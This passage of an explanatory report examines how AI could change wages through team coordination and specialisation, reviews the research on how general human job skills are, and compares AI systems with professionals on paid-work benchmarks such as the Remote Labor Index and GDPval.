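| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill:

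competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it suits work that needs both skills, such as producing software that people can't use without instructions. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5, even though no member's skills have improved.

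Output also depends on the size of the team. For a team of m people with average coordination c, it is:

output per person = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

As in Becker and Murphy's model, a larger team gains from dividing the work (the middle term), but working together also reduces output (the last term). If c is below 1, this loss eventually outweighs the gain, and the best team size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For coders and writers, that is six people. Each member of a six-person team produces 13.8 units if the team has three coders and three writers, compared with 5.0 if all six are coders.

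Adding a coordinator to a mixed team of six raises its total output by 8.3 units, from 82.7 to 91.0, even though coordinators come last on any individual test and one working alone would produce only 2.3 units. A seventh member who was equally weak at coding and writing but had ordinary coordination of 0.75 would raise the total to only 85.2, so most of the gain comes from the other six losing less of their output when they work together. Output per coder or writer rises from 13.8 to 15.2 with the coordinator.

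### What happens when AI arrives

A unit of output initially sells for 0.30. Specialists (coders and writers) earn 4.15 each, coordinators earn 2.41, and anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25. AI is then introduced with the competence of the average person working alone (1.69) and average coordination (0.78). Firms can run any number of identical copies at a cost of 1 each.

An AI firm does best with seven copies, which produce 4.9 units each. This is far less than people in a mixed team produce, but each unit costs only about 0.20. AI firms enter until the price falls to that level. All 14 people keep working, but specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30. Specialists lose a little less than the fall in price would imply because about seven of them join firms made up almost entirely of AI, where each specialist saves the firm the cost of 2.9 copies.

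Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in different ways.

| AI in the economy | Skill at each task | Coordination | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Matches the average person alone | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Passes the coordination threshold | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
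| Does both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

When AI beats everyone at both tasks, coordinators earn more than specialists because they raise the output of very productive AI copies. Above a coordination threshold of 1, adding copies always raises output per copy, so a single AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market, even if its copies are mediocre coders and writers. In smaller markets, specialists still find work through comparative advantage, but at much lower pay.

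Current AI seems to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that put AI's coordination between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a large team of agents would raise its output by about 40–60%. They caution that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner.

Everyone keeps working in the first AI scenario, and nearly everyone does in the others, but this result depends on the low outside option of 0.25. In a separate example, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, give AI a skill of 4 at both tasks and gradually improve its coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

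### How lopsided people are

Coding and writing skill have a correlation of about −0.75 across the 14 people, the opposite of the positive manifold. A mixed team's advantage shrinks quickly as skills become more even. If coders had skills of 7 and 3 instead of 9 and 1, their competence on their own would be 4.2, and a mixed team's competence of 5 would be only 19% higher.

The DeepMind team also tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report. They found that a score in one field barely predicted a score in another, and that pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The sample is small compared with a century of research showing positive correlations between such scores, but even a correlation of 0.4 would leave many people with uneven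 scores.

Uneven skills are more plausible at work than on mental tests, because training takes time. A surgeon and an electrician may have similar test scores and still be unable to do each other's jobs. Mosaic intelligence would then be mostly learned, as Becker and Murphy believed comparative advantage was.

The harmonic mean matters just as much. With an ordinary average, a coder alone would have a competence of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the same as the mixed team, so mixing coders with writers would gain nothing. However, the formula may understate what real teams gain. It averages everyone's skills, so a coder's poor writing lowers the team's competence even when a writer is available. In another version of the model, where people divide their time between the tasks as well as possible, a mixed team has four times the competence of a lone coder, compared with 2.8 times in the main example.

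### Letting AI copies specialise

The AI in the first scenario is weaker than "average" suggests. Its coding skill is 1.69, less than a fifth of a coder's, because Imas and colleagues averaged people's competence when working alone, and each person's weaker skill lowers that competence. The 14 people have an average skill of 4.43 in both coding and writing. An AI with a skill of 4.43 in both would be average at each task, but its competence of 4.43 would be more than twice that of any of the 14 people working alone. Its skills would be more even than most people's, as would those of a system at the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties.

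Seven copies of this AI would produce 91.0 units, the same as three coders, three writers and a coordinator. By the paper's own formulas, specialists' pay would then fall to 1.06 instead of 2.90.

The model also assumes that all copies of the AI have the same skills, although developers could presumably train some copies to code and others to write. Suppose each copy has a skill of 8.43 at one task and 0.94 at the other. Working alone, each copy still has a competence of 1.69, so it would score the same as the original AI on a test of single agents. In mixed teams, the copies have a competence of 4.68, and each produces almost as much as a person in the best human team.

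| AI | Competence alone | Output per copy | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.69 | 4.9 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Average at each skill | 4.43 | 13.0 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Specialised copies | 1.69 | 13.7 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Everyone would still work, because even the lowest of these wages is above 0.25. But the human team's large advantage in output would disappear, because it came from assuming that people specialise and AI copies don't.

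Fixing the supply of humans, by contrast, helps the AI compete. Specialists earn over 16 times their outside option because there are only 12 of them. If anyone could become a coder or a writer at no cost, more people would do so until pay fell to the outside option of 0.25. A unit of output would then cost less than 0.02, under a tenth of what it costs the original AI, so the AI could not compete. Real training is slow and expensive, so the example is more realistic for the first few years after AI arrives than for the following generation.

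### Combining partial solutions

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) examines how wages change when developers remove AI's weak spots, as Demis Hassabis wants to do. It models a firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a dedicated helper. People or machines can take either role. Each problem has two dimensions, and solving it requires enough knowledge in both.

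Suppose the dimensions are finance and law, and a problem's difficulty in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An AI has knowledge of 0.9 in finance and 0.3 in law, so it can solve 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of problems alone. A person has 0.2 in finance and 0.8 in law. Helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one.

If the AI and the person can combine partial solutions, the AI handles the finance, the person handles the law, and together they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of problems. If they can't, the person helps only with problems that person could have solved alone, and these are rare because the person knows little finance. The table shows what a person earns, measured in solved problems, when the AI's legal knowledge improves from 0.3 to 0.6.

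| | AI's law at 0.3 | AI's law at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| They can combine partial solutions | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| They cannot | 0.27 | 0.35 |

In the first case, the improvement only means that the AI needs the person's help less often, and the pair can't solve anything new. In the second case, the AI learns to solve problems that neither could solve before. The firm does best to have the person attempt problems and the AI help, so the person gains from the AI's improvement.

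Ide and Talamàs prove that when partial solutions can be combined and people are strong enough in one dimension, wages are highest with an AI that is useless in that dimension and perfect in the other. When partial solutions can't be combined and people are weak enough in one dimension, wages are highest with an AI that is perfect in both. A more capable AI always raises total output, and improving an AI where it is already strong never lowers wages.

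Ide and Talamàs assume that machines are plentiful and that all people are identical, so an all-human team gains nothing from combining different skills. They also fix the price of output, so cheap AI production can't lower pay by making the product cheaper, as it does in *Organizing Intelligence*. Experiments could answer the central question in their model. They note that studies of people working with AI typically don't separate the two kinds of help. A researcher could do so by giving pairs problems that neither member can solve alone and checking how often they succeed together.

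### A generalist agent among specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market of AI agents. All the agents in a given market run on the same fixed language model but differ in their written instructions and sometimes their tools. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward for completing the task. Agents also pay rent. The system deletes those that run out of money and creates variants of the successful ones.

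In one test, the agents answered financial questions using company filings, and each specialist had only one of four tools. After 30 training tasks, the specialists scored 60% on 20 new ones, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools. That is a difference of three questions, which chance could easily explain.

Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to the market. It briefly multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent. The specialists in company filings and in web searches each grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's instructions had filled with broad advice, such as to check sources against each other, while the filings specialist's covered its own common mistakes, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division.

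This shows that having every tool wasn't enough to take over this market, but it is weak evidence that specialists do better work. A new agent's bid is fixed just above the highest rival bid the first time the agent could act. This guarantees it a turn, but it also means that bids don't reflect an agent's record. The experiment also changed only instructions, so it can't show what would happen if the generalist could learn.

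Every specialist was a copy of one general model, so the result doesn't favour human specialists over general AI either. It suggests that copies can divide up work when given only different instructions and tools, which makes the assumption in *Organizing Intelligence* that AI workers are identical harder to defend.

### The team as a yardstick

In a post about the research, Imas calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object." The possible standards are far apart in the worked example. With coordination of 0.78, an AI needs a skill of 1.69 at both tasks to match the average person working alone, and about 4.7 to match the output per worker of the best human team. Specialists would prefer their outside option only once the AI's skill reached about 19, more than twice that of the best human coder, because a copy costs four times the lowest pay they would accept. An individual test could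 establish that the AI had passed the first of these levels, but not how far it was from the other two.

The specialised copies show a more serious problem with comparing an AI with one person. They score the same individually as the original AI but produce almost three times as much in a team. A forecaster who knew only how each system compared with a person would predict the same team output for both, and would be badly wrong about at least one.

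In the companion essay *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that benchmarks of single agents don't measure how agents coordinate. They recommend measuring how output grows as researchers add identical copies of an agent, each with a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers would also need to test mixtures of differently trained copies, because testing only identical ones could understate what an AI team can do. Such tests would matter even more if Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) are right in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents instead of a single general-purpose mind.

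Using a team as the benchmark requires choosing who is in it, how long its members have worked together and how much they cost. The ARC Prize Foundation pools individual scores when it says that humans can solve 100% of its games. Pooling avoids these choices but doesn't measure teamwork, because the players never had to coordinate. Comparing AI with one person is still reasonable for work done alone, such as freelance translation. For a hospital or a software company, AI should be compared with a working team, including that team's meetings and misunderstandings.

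## Labour-market evidence on how general workers' skills are

Economic models of specialisation have to assume something about how uneven workers' skills are. Labour-market data can test that assumption, but the evidence seems to conflict. Scores on a general mental test partly predict performance in almost any job, which suggests that good workers in different jobs have something in common. Yet people who move to a very different occupation usually take a large pay cut, which suggests much of what they had learned was useful only in the old one.

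### Mental tests and job performance

Psychologists who study hiring use "validity" in a narrow sense, to mean the correlation between test scores and later job performance. For general mental ability, the standard figure was long 0.51, from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). It comes from US government studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), with over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Supervisors' ratings were the usual measure of performance. The test predicted performance better in more complex jobs.

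| Type of job | Correlation with general mental ability |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity (over 60% of jobs) | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

Schmidt and Hunter also concluded that general mental ability was the best available predictor of how much people learn in training and on the job. Years of education correlated with job performance at only 0.10.

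These figures are good evidence that one kind of ability helps in many occupations. However, the observed correlation in medium-complexity jobs was only 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

### The correction for range restriction

One correction, which most researchers accept, allows for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Hunter assumed that their ratings correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by √0.60, much as Spearman did with his data on schoolchildren, gives 0.36.

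The other correction is for range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, partly because nearly all of them are tall. In the same way, employers who hire the better applicants end up with staff whose abilities vary less than the applicants' did, and this weakens any correlation that researchers measure among the staff. If U is the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by that of workers' scores, and r is the correlation among workers, the usual formula is:

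corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Hunter put U at 1.5, which raises 0.36 to about 0.5. However, he had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated their spread as the applicants' spread.

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this U was far too high. The employers in these studies had not used the GATB in hiring, so selection could narrow the range of GATB scores only indirectly. An employer who hires the top half of applicants on a test reduces the spread of test scores to 60%, so U is 1.67. One who hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5 reduces the spread only to about 90%, so U is 1.11 and 0.36 is corrected to just under 0.4. Sackett and colleagues found that no common alternative to mental tests correlated with them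 much above 0.5.

They concluded that omitting the correction would cause only a small underestimate, while Hunter's version caused a large overestimate. They then combined four sets of studies, correcting only for unreliable ratings.

| Studies | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Older GATB studies, all jobs | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Newer GATB studies | 0.21 | 0.27 |
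| European Community | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Average, weighted by sample size | | 0.31 |

Range restriction explains 0.15 of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31, and the remaining 0.05 comes from using other data and including jobs of every complexity.

### Replies to the lower estimate

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object that Sackett and colleagues assumed the amount of range restriction instead of measuring it. The GATB manual reports the spread of scores for each group of workers, and Hunter's figure came from those data. The range can also narrow after hiring, since weak performers may lose their jobs and strong ones may win promotion. Ones and Viswesvaran would accept cutting Hunter's estimate of the applicants' spread by 10%, because applicants for any one job vary a little less than the whole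 workforce.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues then estimated that applicants' scores varied only 6% more than workers' scores in the newer GATB studies, which covered about 38,000 people. They also cite Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso, who went back to hundreds of reports on the older studies and found less restriction than Hunter had. The table applies the formula above to the same starting figure of 0.36.

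| Source of the estimate | U | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Newer GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's figure, less 10% | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Hunter's figure, less 10% | 1.35 | 0.46 |
| Hunter's figure | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For medium-complexity jobs in that period, a correlation of about 0.4 looks more likely than either 0.31 or 0.51. It could be somewhat higher, because the newer formula for indirect range restriction, which Ones and Viswesvaran prefer, gives larger corrections. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) also disputes the case for omitting the correction. Several of the critics have since co-written *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

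Another objection is that supervisors' ratings may be an incomplete measure of performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that supervisors may not see much of what their staff can do. In one collection of studies, mental ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work, before correction for range restriction. In a large US Army project, the corrected correlations were 0.15 with ratings and 0.63 with technical proficiency.

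This is probably the more important objection for comparing people with machines, because definitions of AGI mostly concern what a system can do, and a hands-on test comes closer to measuring that than a supervisor's opinion does. But the army's measure of proficiency also included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. Sackett and colleagues agree that their estimate applies only to supervisors' ratings, and that mental ability probably matters more for training and for technical parts of a job.

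### Lower correlations in recent studies

Newer studies give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The drop is surprising because work has, if anything, become more complex, and mental ability used to matter most in complex jobs.

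In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the variance in performance explained by mental ability had fallen from as much as 42.3% to as little as 2.6%. Over the same time, applicants for any given occupation had become more alike in their test scores. They attribute this to education, since employers increasingly demand a degree, which screens people for ability before they can apply.

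If that is right, the low modern figures partly reflect selection that happens before anyone applies. They are still the relevant figures for an employer choosing among actual applicants. But measuring how much general ability matters across the human range requires a much broader group than the applicants for one job. Hunter's pooled sample of workers, although a poor substitute for applicants, is closer to that broader group.

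### What a correlation of 0.31 means

The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.31 means that test scores account for about 10% of the variance in rated performance. A more intuitive measure is how often the higher-scoring worker in a random pair is also the better performer. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column assumes that test scores and performance each follow a bell curve.

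| Correlation | Variance explained | Higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% of pairs |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% of pairs |
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% of pairs |

Like g itself, the 10% figure describes only differences between people. It leaves out every ability that all the workers share, so it doesn't mean that general ability makes up a tenth of what a job requires.

These studies also don't show that someone good at one job would be good at another, because each worker in them had only one job. If general ability were all that two jobs had in common, and it correlated with performance in each at 0.31, then the same people's performance in the two jobs would correlate at 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.1. With Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51, the correlation would be 0.26. Other traits would raise it. Schmidt and Hunter gave conscientiousness a validity of 0.31 and found it unrelated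 to mental ability, so it would add another 0.1. Even so, a single test score can be useful in every occupation while leaving most of the differences between workers in each one unexplained.

Psychologists had largely agreed that adding scores for narrower abilities, such as spatial reasoning, to a general ability score barely improves predictions of job performance. Nye, Ma and Wee, in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2022), suspect this is because researchers mostly tested the narrow abilities that overlap most with general ability. Economists have studied the same issue using wages.

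### How far skills carry over to a new occupation

In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) measured how similar German occupations are by comparing the tasks people do in them. The data on tasks came from a survey of 30,000 employees, and the data on jobs and wages came from social security records covering more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001.

They explain the idea with two kinds of task, analytical and manual. Each occupation gives analytical tasks a weight between 0 and 1, and manual tasks get the rest. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their analytical weights, and the share of task skills a worker keeps after moving is:

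share kept = 1 − distance

A worker who moves from an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of these skills, while one who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none. In the real data, bakers and cooks do very similar tasks, and the most distant move is from banker to unskilled construction worker.

People who changed occupation were much more likely to choose a similar one than if their previous job had made no difference. Moves to less similar occupations became rarer as workers gained experience. Workers who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation lost 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to a very different one lost almost three times as much.

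Gathmann and Schönberg emphasise that skills are more portable between occupations than economists had assumed, but the large losses after moves to distant occupations show that this portability has limits. Among university graduates, skills tied to particular tasks explained at least 40% of wage growth over ten years, compared with at least 25% for workers with medium qualifications and 35% for those with low ones. The published version of *How general is human capital?* (2010) puts the highest share at 52%. The most educated workers, whom many definitions of AGI use as the standard, therefore depended most on task-specific skills.

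### Mismatched abilities and relative strengths

In *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2020) studied American workers whose abilities did not fit their jobs. They defined this mismatch as the gap between the skills an occupation requires and a worker's abilities to learn those skills.

For example, suppose a worker is at the 80th percentile in mathematics and the 40th in verbal ability. One job requires exactly those levels, and another requires the reverse. The first job fits the worker perfectly, while the second differs from the worker's level by 40 percentile points on each ability. Comparing averages would not show this difference, because the worker's abilities and both jobs' requirements average to the 60th percentile.

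Guvenen and colleagues estimate that moving from the worst-matched tenth of workers to the best-matched tenth can raise wages by 11% a year for the rest of a career. A badly matched worker also learns less on the job, and so earns less in later occupations. In their model, mismatches arise because people don't fully know their own abilities and discover them gradually by working.

If only general ability mattered, such mismatches would have no effect as long as the overall level was right. The 11% figure shows that a person's mix of abilities matters as well as their average, although it comes from comparing the extremes, and most workers would gain less from a better match.

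Relative strengths also help predict which field people enter. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 Americans who had taken the SAT, a college admissions test, by age 13 and scored in the top 1% for their age. More than 25 years after the test, those with higher total scores had accomplished more. Those who had scored higher in mathematics than on the verbal section were more likely to hold patents or academic posts in science, while those with the opposite pattern were more likely to have published novels or to hold posts in the humanities.

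The scientists may still have been good with words, since a child in this group could score lower on verbal ability than on mathematics and still have better verbal skills than nearly all their classmates. People tend to build a career on what they do best, so even a modest imbalance at 13 can lead to very different skills at 40. The pattern might also be weaker in the general population, because abilities seem to correlate less strongly among very able people like those in this sample.

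### Inventors become narrower

In a paper published in 2009, Jones tested his argument that growing knowledge forces inventors to specialise. He combined American patent records with the ages of 55,000 inventors. Over time, inventors were older when they first patented something, worked in narrower fields and belonged to larger teams. These trends held across a wide range of technologies and research settings. The average age at which great inventors and Nobel Prize winners made their main contribution also rose, by six years during the 20th century.

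Changes in how universities and companies organise research could also have contributed to each trend. But human learning ability can't have changed enough in a few decades to explain why inventors became so much more specialised. Their specialisation is therefore better evidence about how much there is to know than about how general the human mind is.

### Learning one trade and practising many

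General ability and specialised skills are compatible if ability mainly determines how quickly and how well people learn. Suppose a typical person takes four years to become a competent electrician and an unusually able person takes two. The able person might have the same advantage in accountancy or nursing. A test of general ability would then predict success in all three occupations, but after two years of training as an electrician, the able person could do only that job.

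Forgetting may make it even harder to keep up several trades. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017) modelled a labour market in which workers gain cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills by using them and lose them through disuse. Under that assumption, someone who rotated among ten trades would lose skills in some while practising others.

In *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) found that test scores predicted the performance of 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations about equally well however long they had served. If ability affected only the speed of learning, slower learners would eventually catch up, and the scores would predict less as workers gained experience. Workers may have kept meeting new problems, or abler people may have reached a higher final level. In either case, general ability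 seems to help with doing a job as well as with learning it.

### What choice and selection hide

Most of these findings come from people in jobs they chose and were hired for. Hardly anyone with very low test scores works as a surgeon, so researchers can't observe how such people would do. Corrections for range restriction assume that the relationship found among workers continues in a straight line among people employers rejected. The further a correction extends beyond the observed workers, the less researchers can check it against data.

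Choice can also make skills look more specialised than they are, because records show only the jobs people took. Workers who move to a distant occupation may differ from those who move to a similar one. If a town's main industry closes, a redundant machinist may take a job stacking shelves because there is no other work nearby. The pay cut then reflects the local shortage of jobs as well as the loss of useful skills. Gathmann and Schönberg adjusted statistically for how well people suit the occupations they choose, but no such adjustment can fully replace random assignment. A better test would train the same people in several unrelated trades, in random order, and compare how quickly they learned each one and how good they became.

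## AI systems compared with professionals on paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so one test is to give AI systems tasks people are paid to do and compare the results with a professional's. The two main benchmarks of this type are the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Both use a specialist in each task as the human standard.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of the three think that a reasonable client would accept its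 work and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects (2.5%). About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, such as an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

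More time, software and feedback account for part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The choice of model still mattered under these conditions. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget.

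The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator along with a 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice that the model was crude.

No single professional would score anywhere near 100%, so a score of 41.3% should not be read as less than half of human level. If the 23 categories were equally common, someone who could match the professionals in two of them and do nothing in the others would score about 9%. Even within their own field, they would sometimes lose to the freelancer who did the original project. Fable 5.2 can therefore probably complete a wider range of these projects than any one person could without retraining. Mazeika and colleagues describe their standard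 as an aggregate of many people's specialised skills, so this is a test of economy-level AI.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations. They are the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total within each of the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

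Experts compared a model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation on a public set of 220 tasks, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In 2025 the experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

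This measure counts ties as successes, so parity is above 50%. If two equally good accountants tied on 20% of tasks, each would win or tie on 60%. Comparing wins with losses is clearer. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%, so it was ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

Later scores on the public tasks are even higher, but Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, also tested models on other tasks of the same kind.

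| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The lower scores could simply mean that the new tasks are harder. But Fable 5 goes from last place to first, which suggests that scores on the public tasks have become a poor guide even to which model is better. (Mercor's scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier win-or-tie rates.)

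Results also differ by sector and occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks that took experts under two hours, and worse as tasks got longer. However, the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as tasks took people longer. The models it tested could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people, may therefore not work outside fields such as software.

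The choice of occupations is also open to dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues think it is a mistake to select them by share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but a test of "most economically valuable work" can't omit the ordinary occupations most people work in.

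### One model, above and below the specialists

GPT-6 Astra passed about a fifth of the freelance projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also helped prove two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and the proof with Astra lowered it to 186. The other result improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had not changed for over 80 years. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

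Calling this system "human-level" would be misleading in both fields. It helped prove results that had defeated specialists in number theory, but it did not match the freelancer on four in five projects. An average would hide these extremes, as GPT-5.4's overall IQ did. More specific statements, such as "usually worse than a professional animator", avoid this problem.

A new theorem shows the best that a system can do, because a mathematician can try many approaches, discard the failures and publish the one proof that works. Anyone with the right training can then check it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a system succeeds on a fixed set of projects, which is more relevant to a client who needs an animation this week. FrontierMath is also a fixed set, however, so selective reporting does not fully explain Astra's strength in mathematics.

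*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because it almost meets this definition but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. For example, it built a website about W. H. Auden's notoriously hard literature course, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model identified neither problem until Mollick complained.

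### Whether narrow systems must beat general ones

Goldfeder and colleagues doubted that an AI trained to do many things could match a specialised one. Astra is evidence against the strongest form of this view. Its developers trained it for office work, programming and much else, and it still contributed to new results in a highly specialised field.

However, these results compare a general model with human specialists. A direct test would compare it with an AI built only for mathematics and trained with the same amount of data and computing power. The specialized AI might do better or cost less. The differences between leading models don't settle the question either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both are general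 models, so the difference probably reflects what their developers concentrated on.

In practice, general AI systems are often combined with narrow tools. On the Remote Labor Index, general models use specialised software for 3D modelling and sound editing. Some of the early agents also used a separate AI model to make videos, and Brand and Burnham note that their work then had that model's weaknesses, such as garbled text. Narrow tools can help a general system, but the quality of the tools may then limit its results.

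### Why doing the tasks is not holding the job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out that models matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason is slow adoption, and another is that GDPval's tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult.

Tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with all the necessary information and nothing else. An employee usually has to find that information or know it from months of earlier work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. METR's comparison of outside contractors with its own staff suggests that people depend on context too.

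Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six more recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of capabilities.

A job also combines tasks that are hard to separate. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) divides preparing a tax return into gathering documents, calculating income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission. If an AI did only the calculations, someone would still have to do the rest and take responsibility for the result.

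Checking takes time too. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review each result, and had to do the task over again when the result was not good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time in minutes is:

4.5 (model) + 109 (review) + 0.61 × 404 (redoing the failures) = 360

The expert would therefore work only about 12% faster with the model than without it. A better model with an 80% win rate would save much more time, cutting the total to about 194 minutes.

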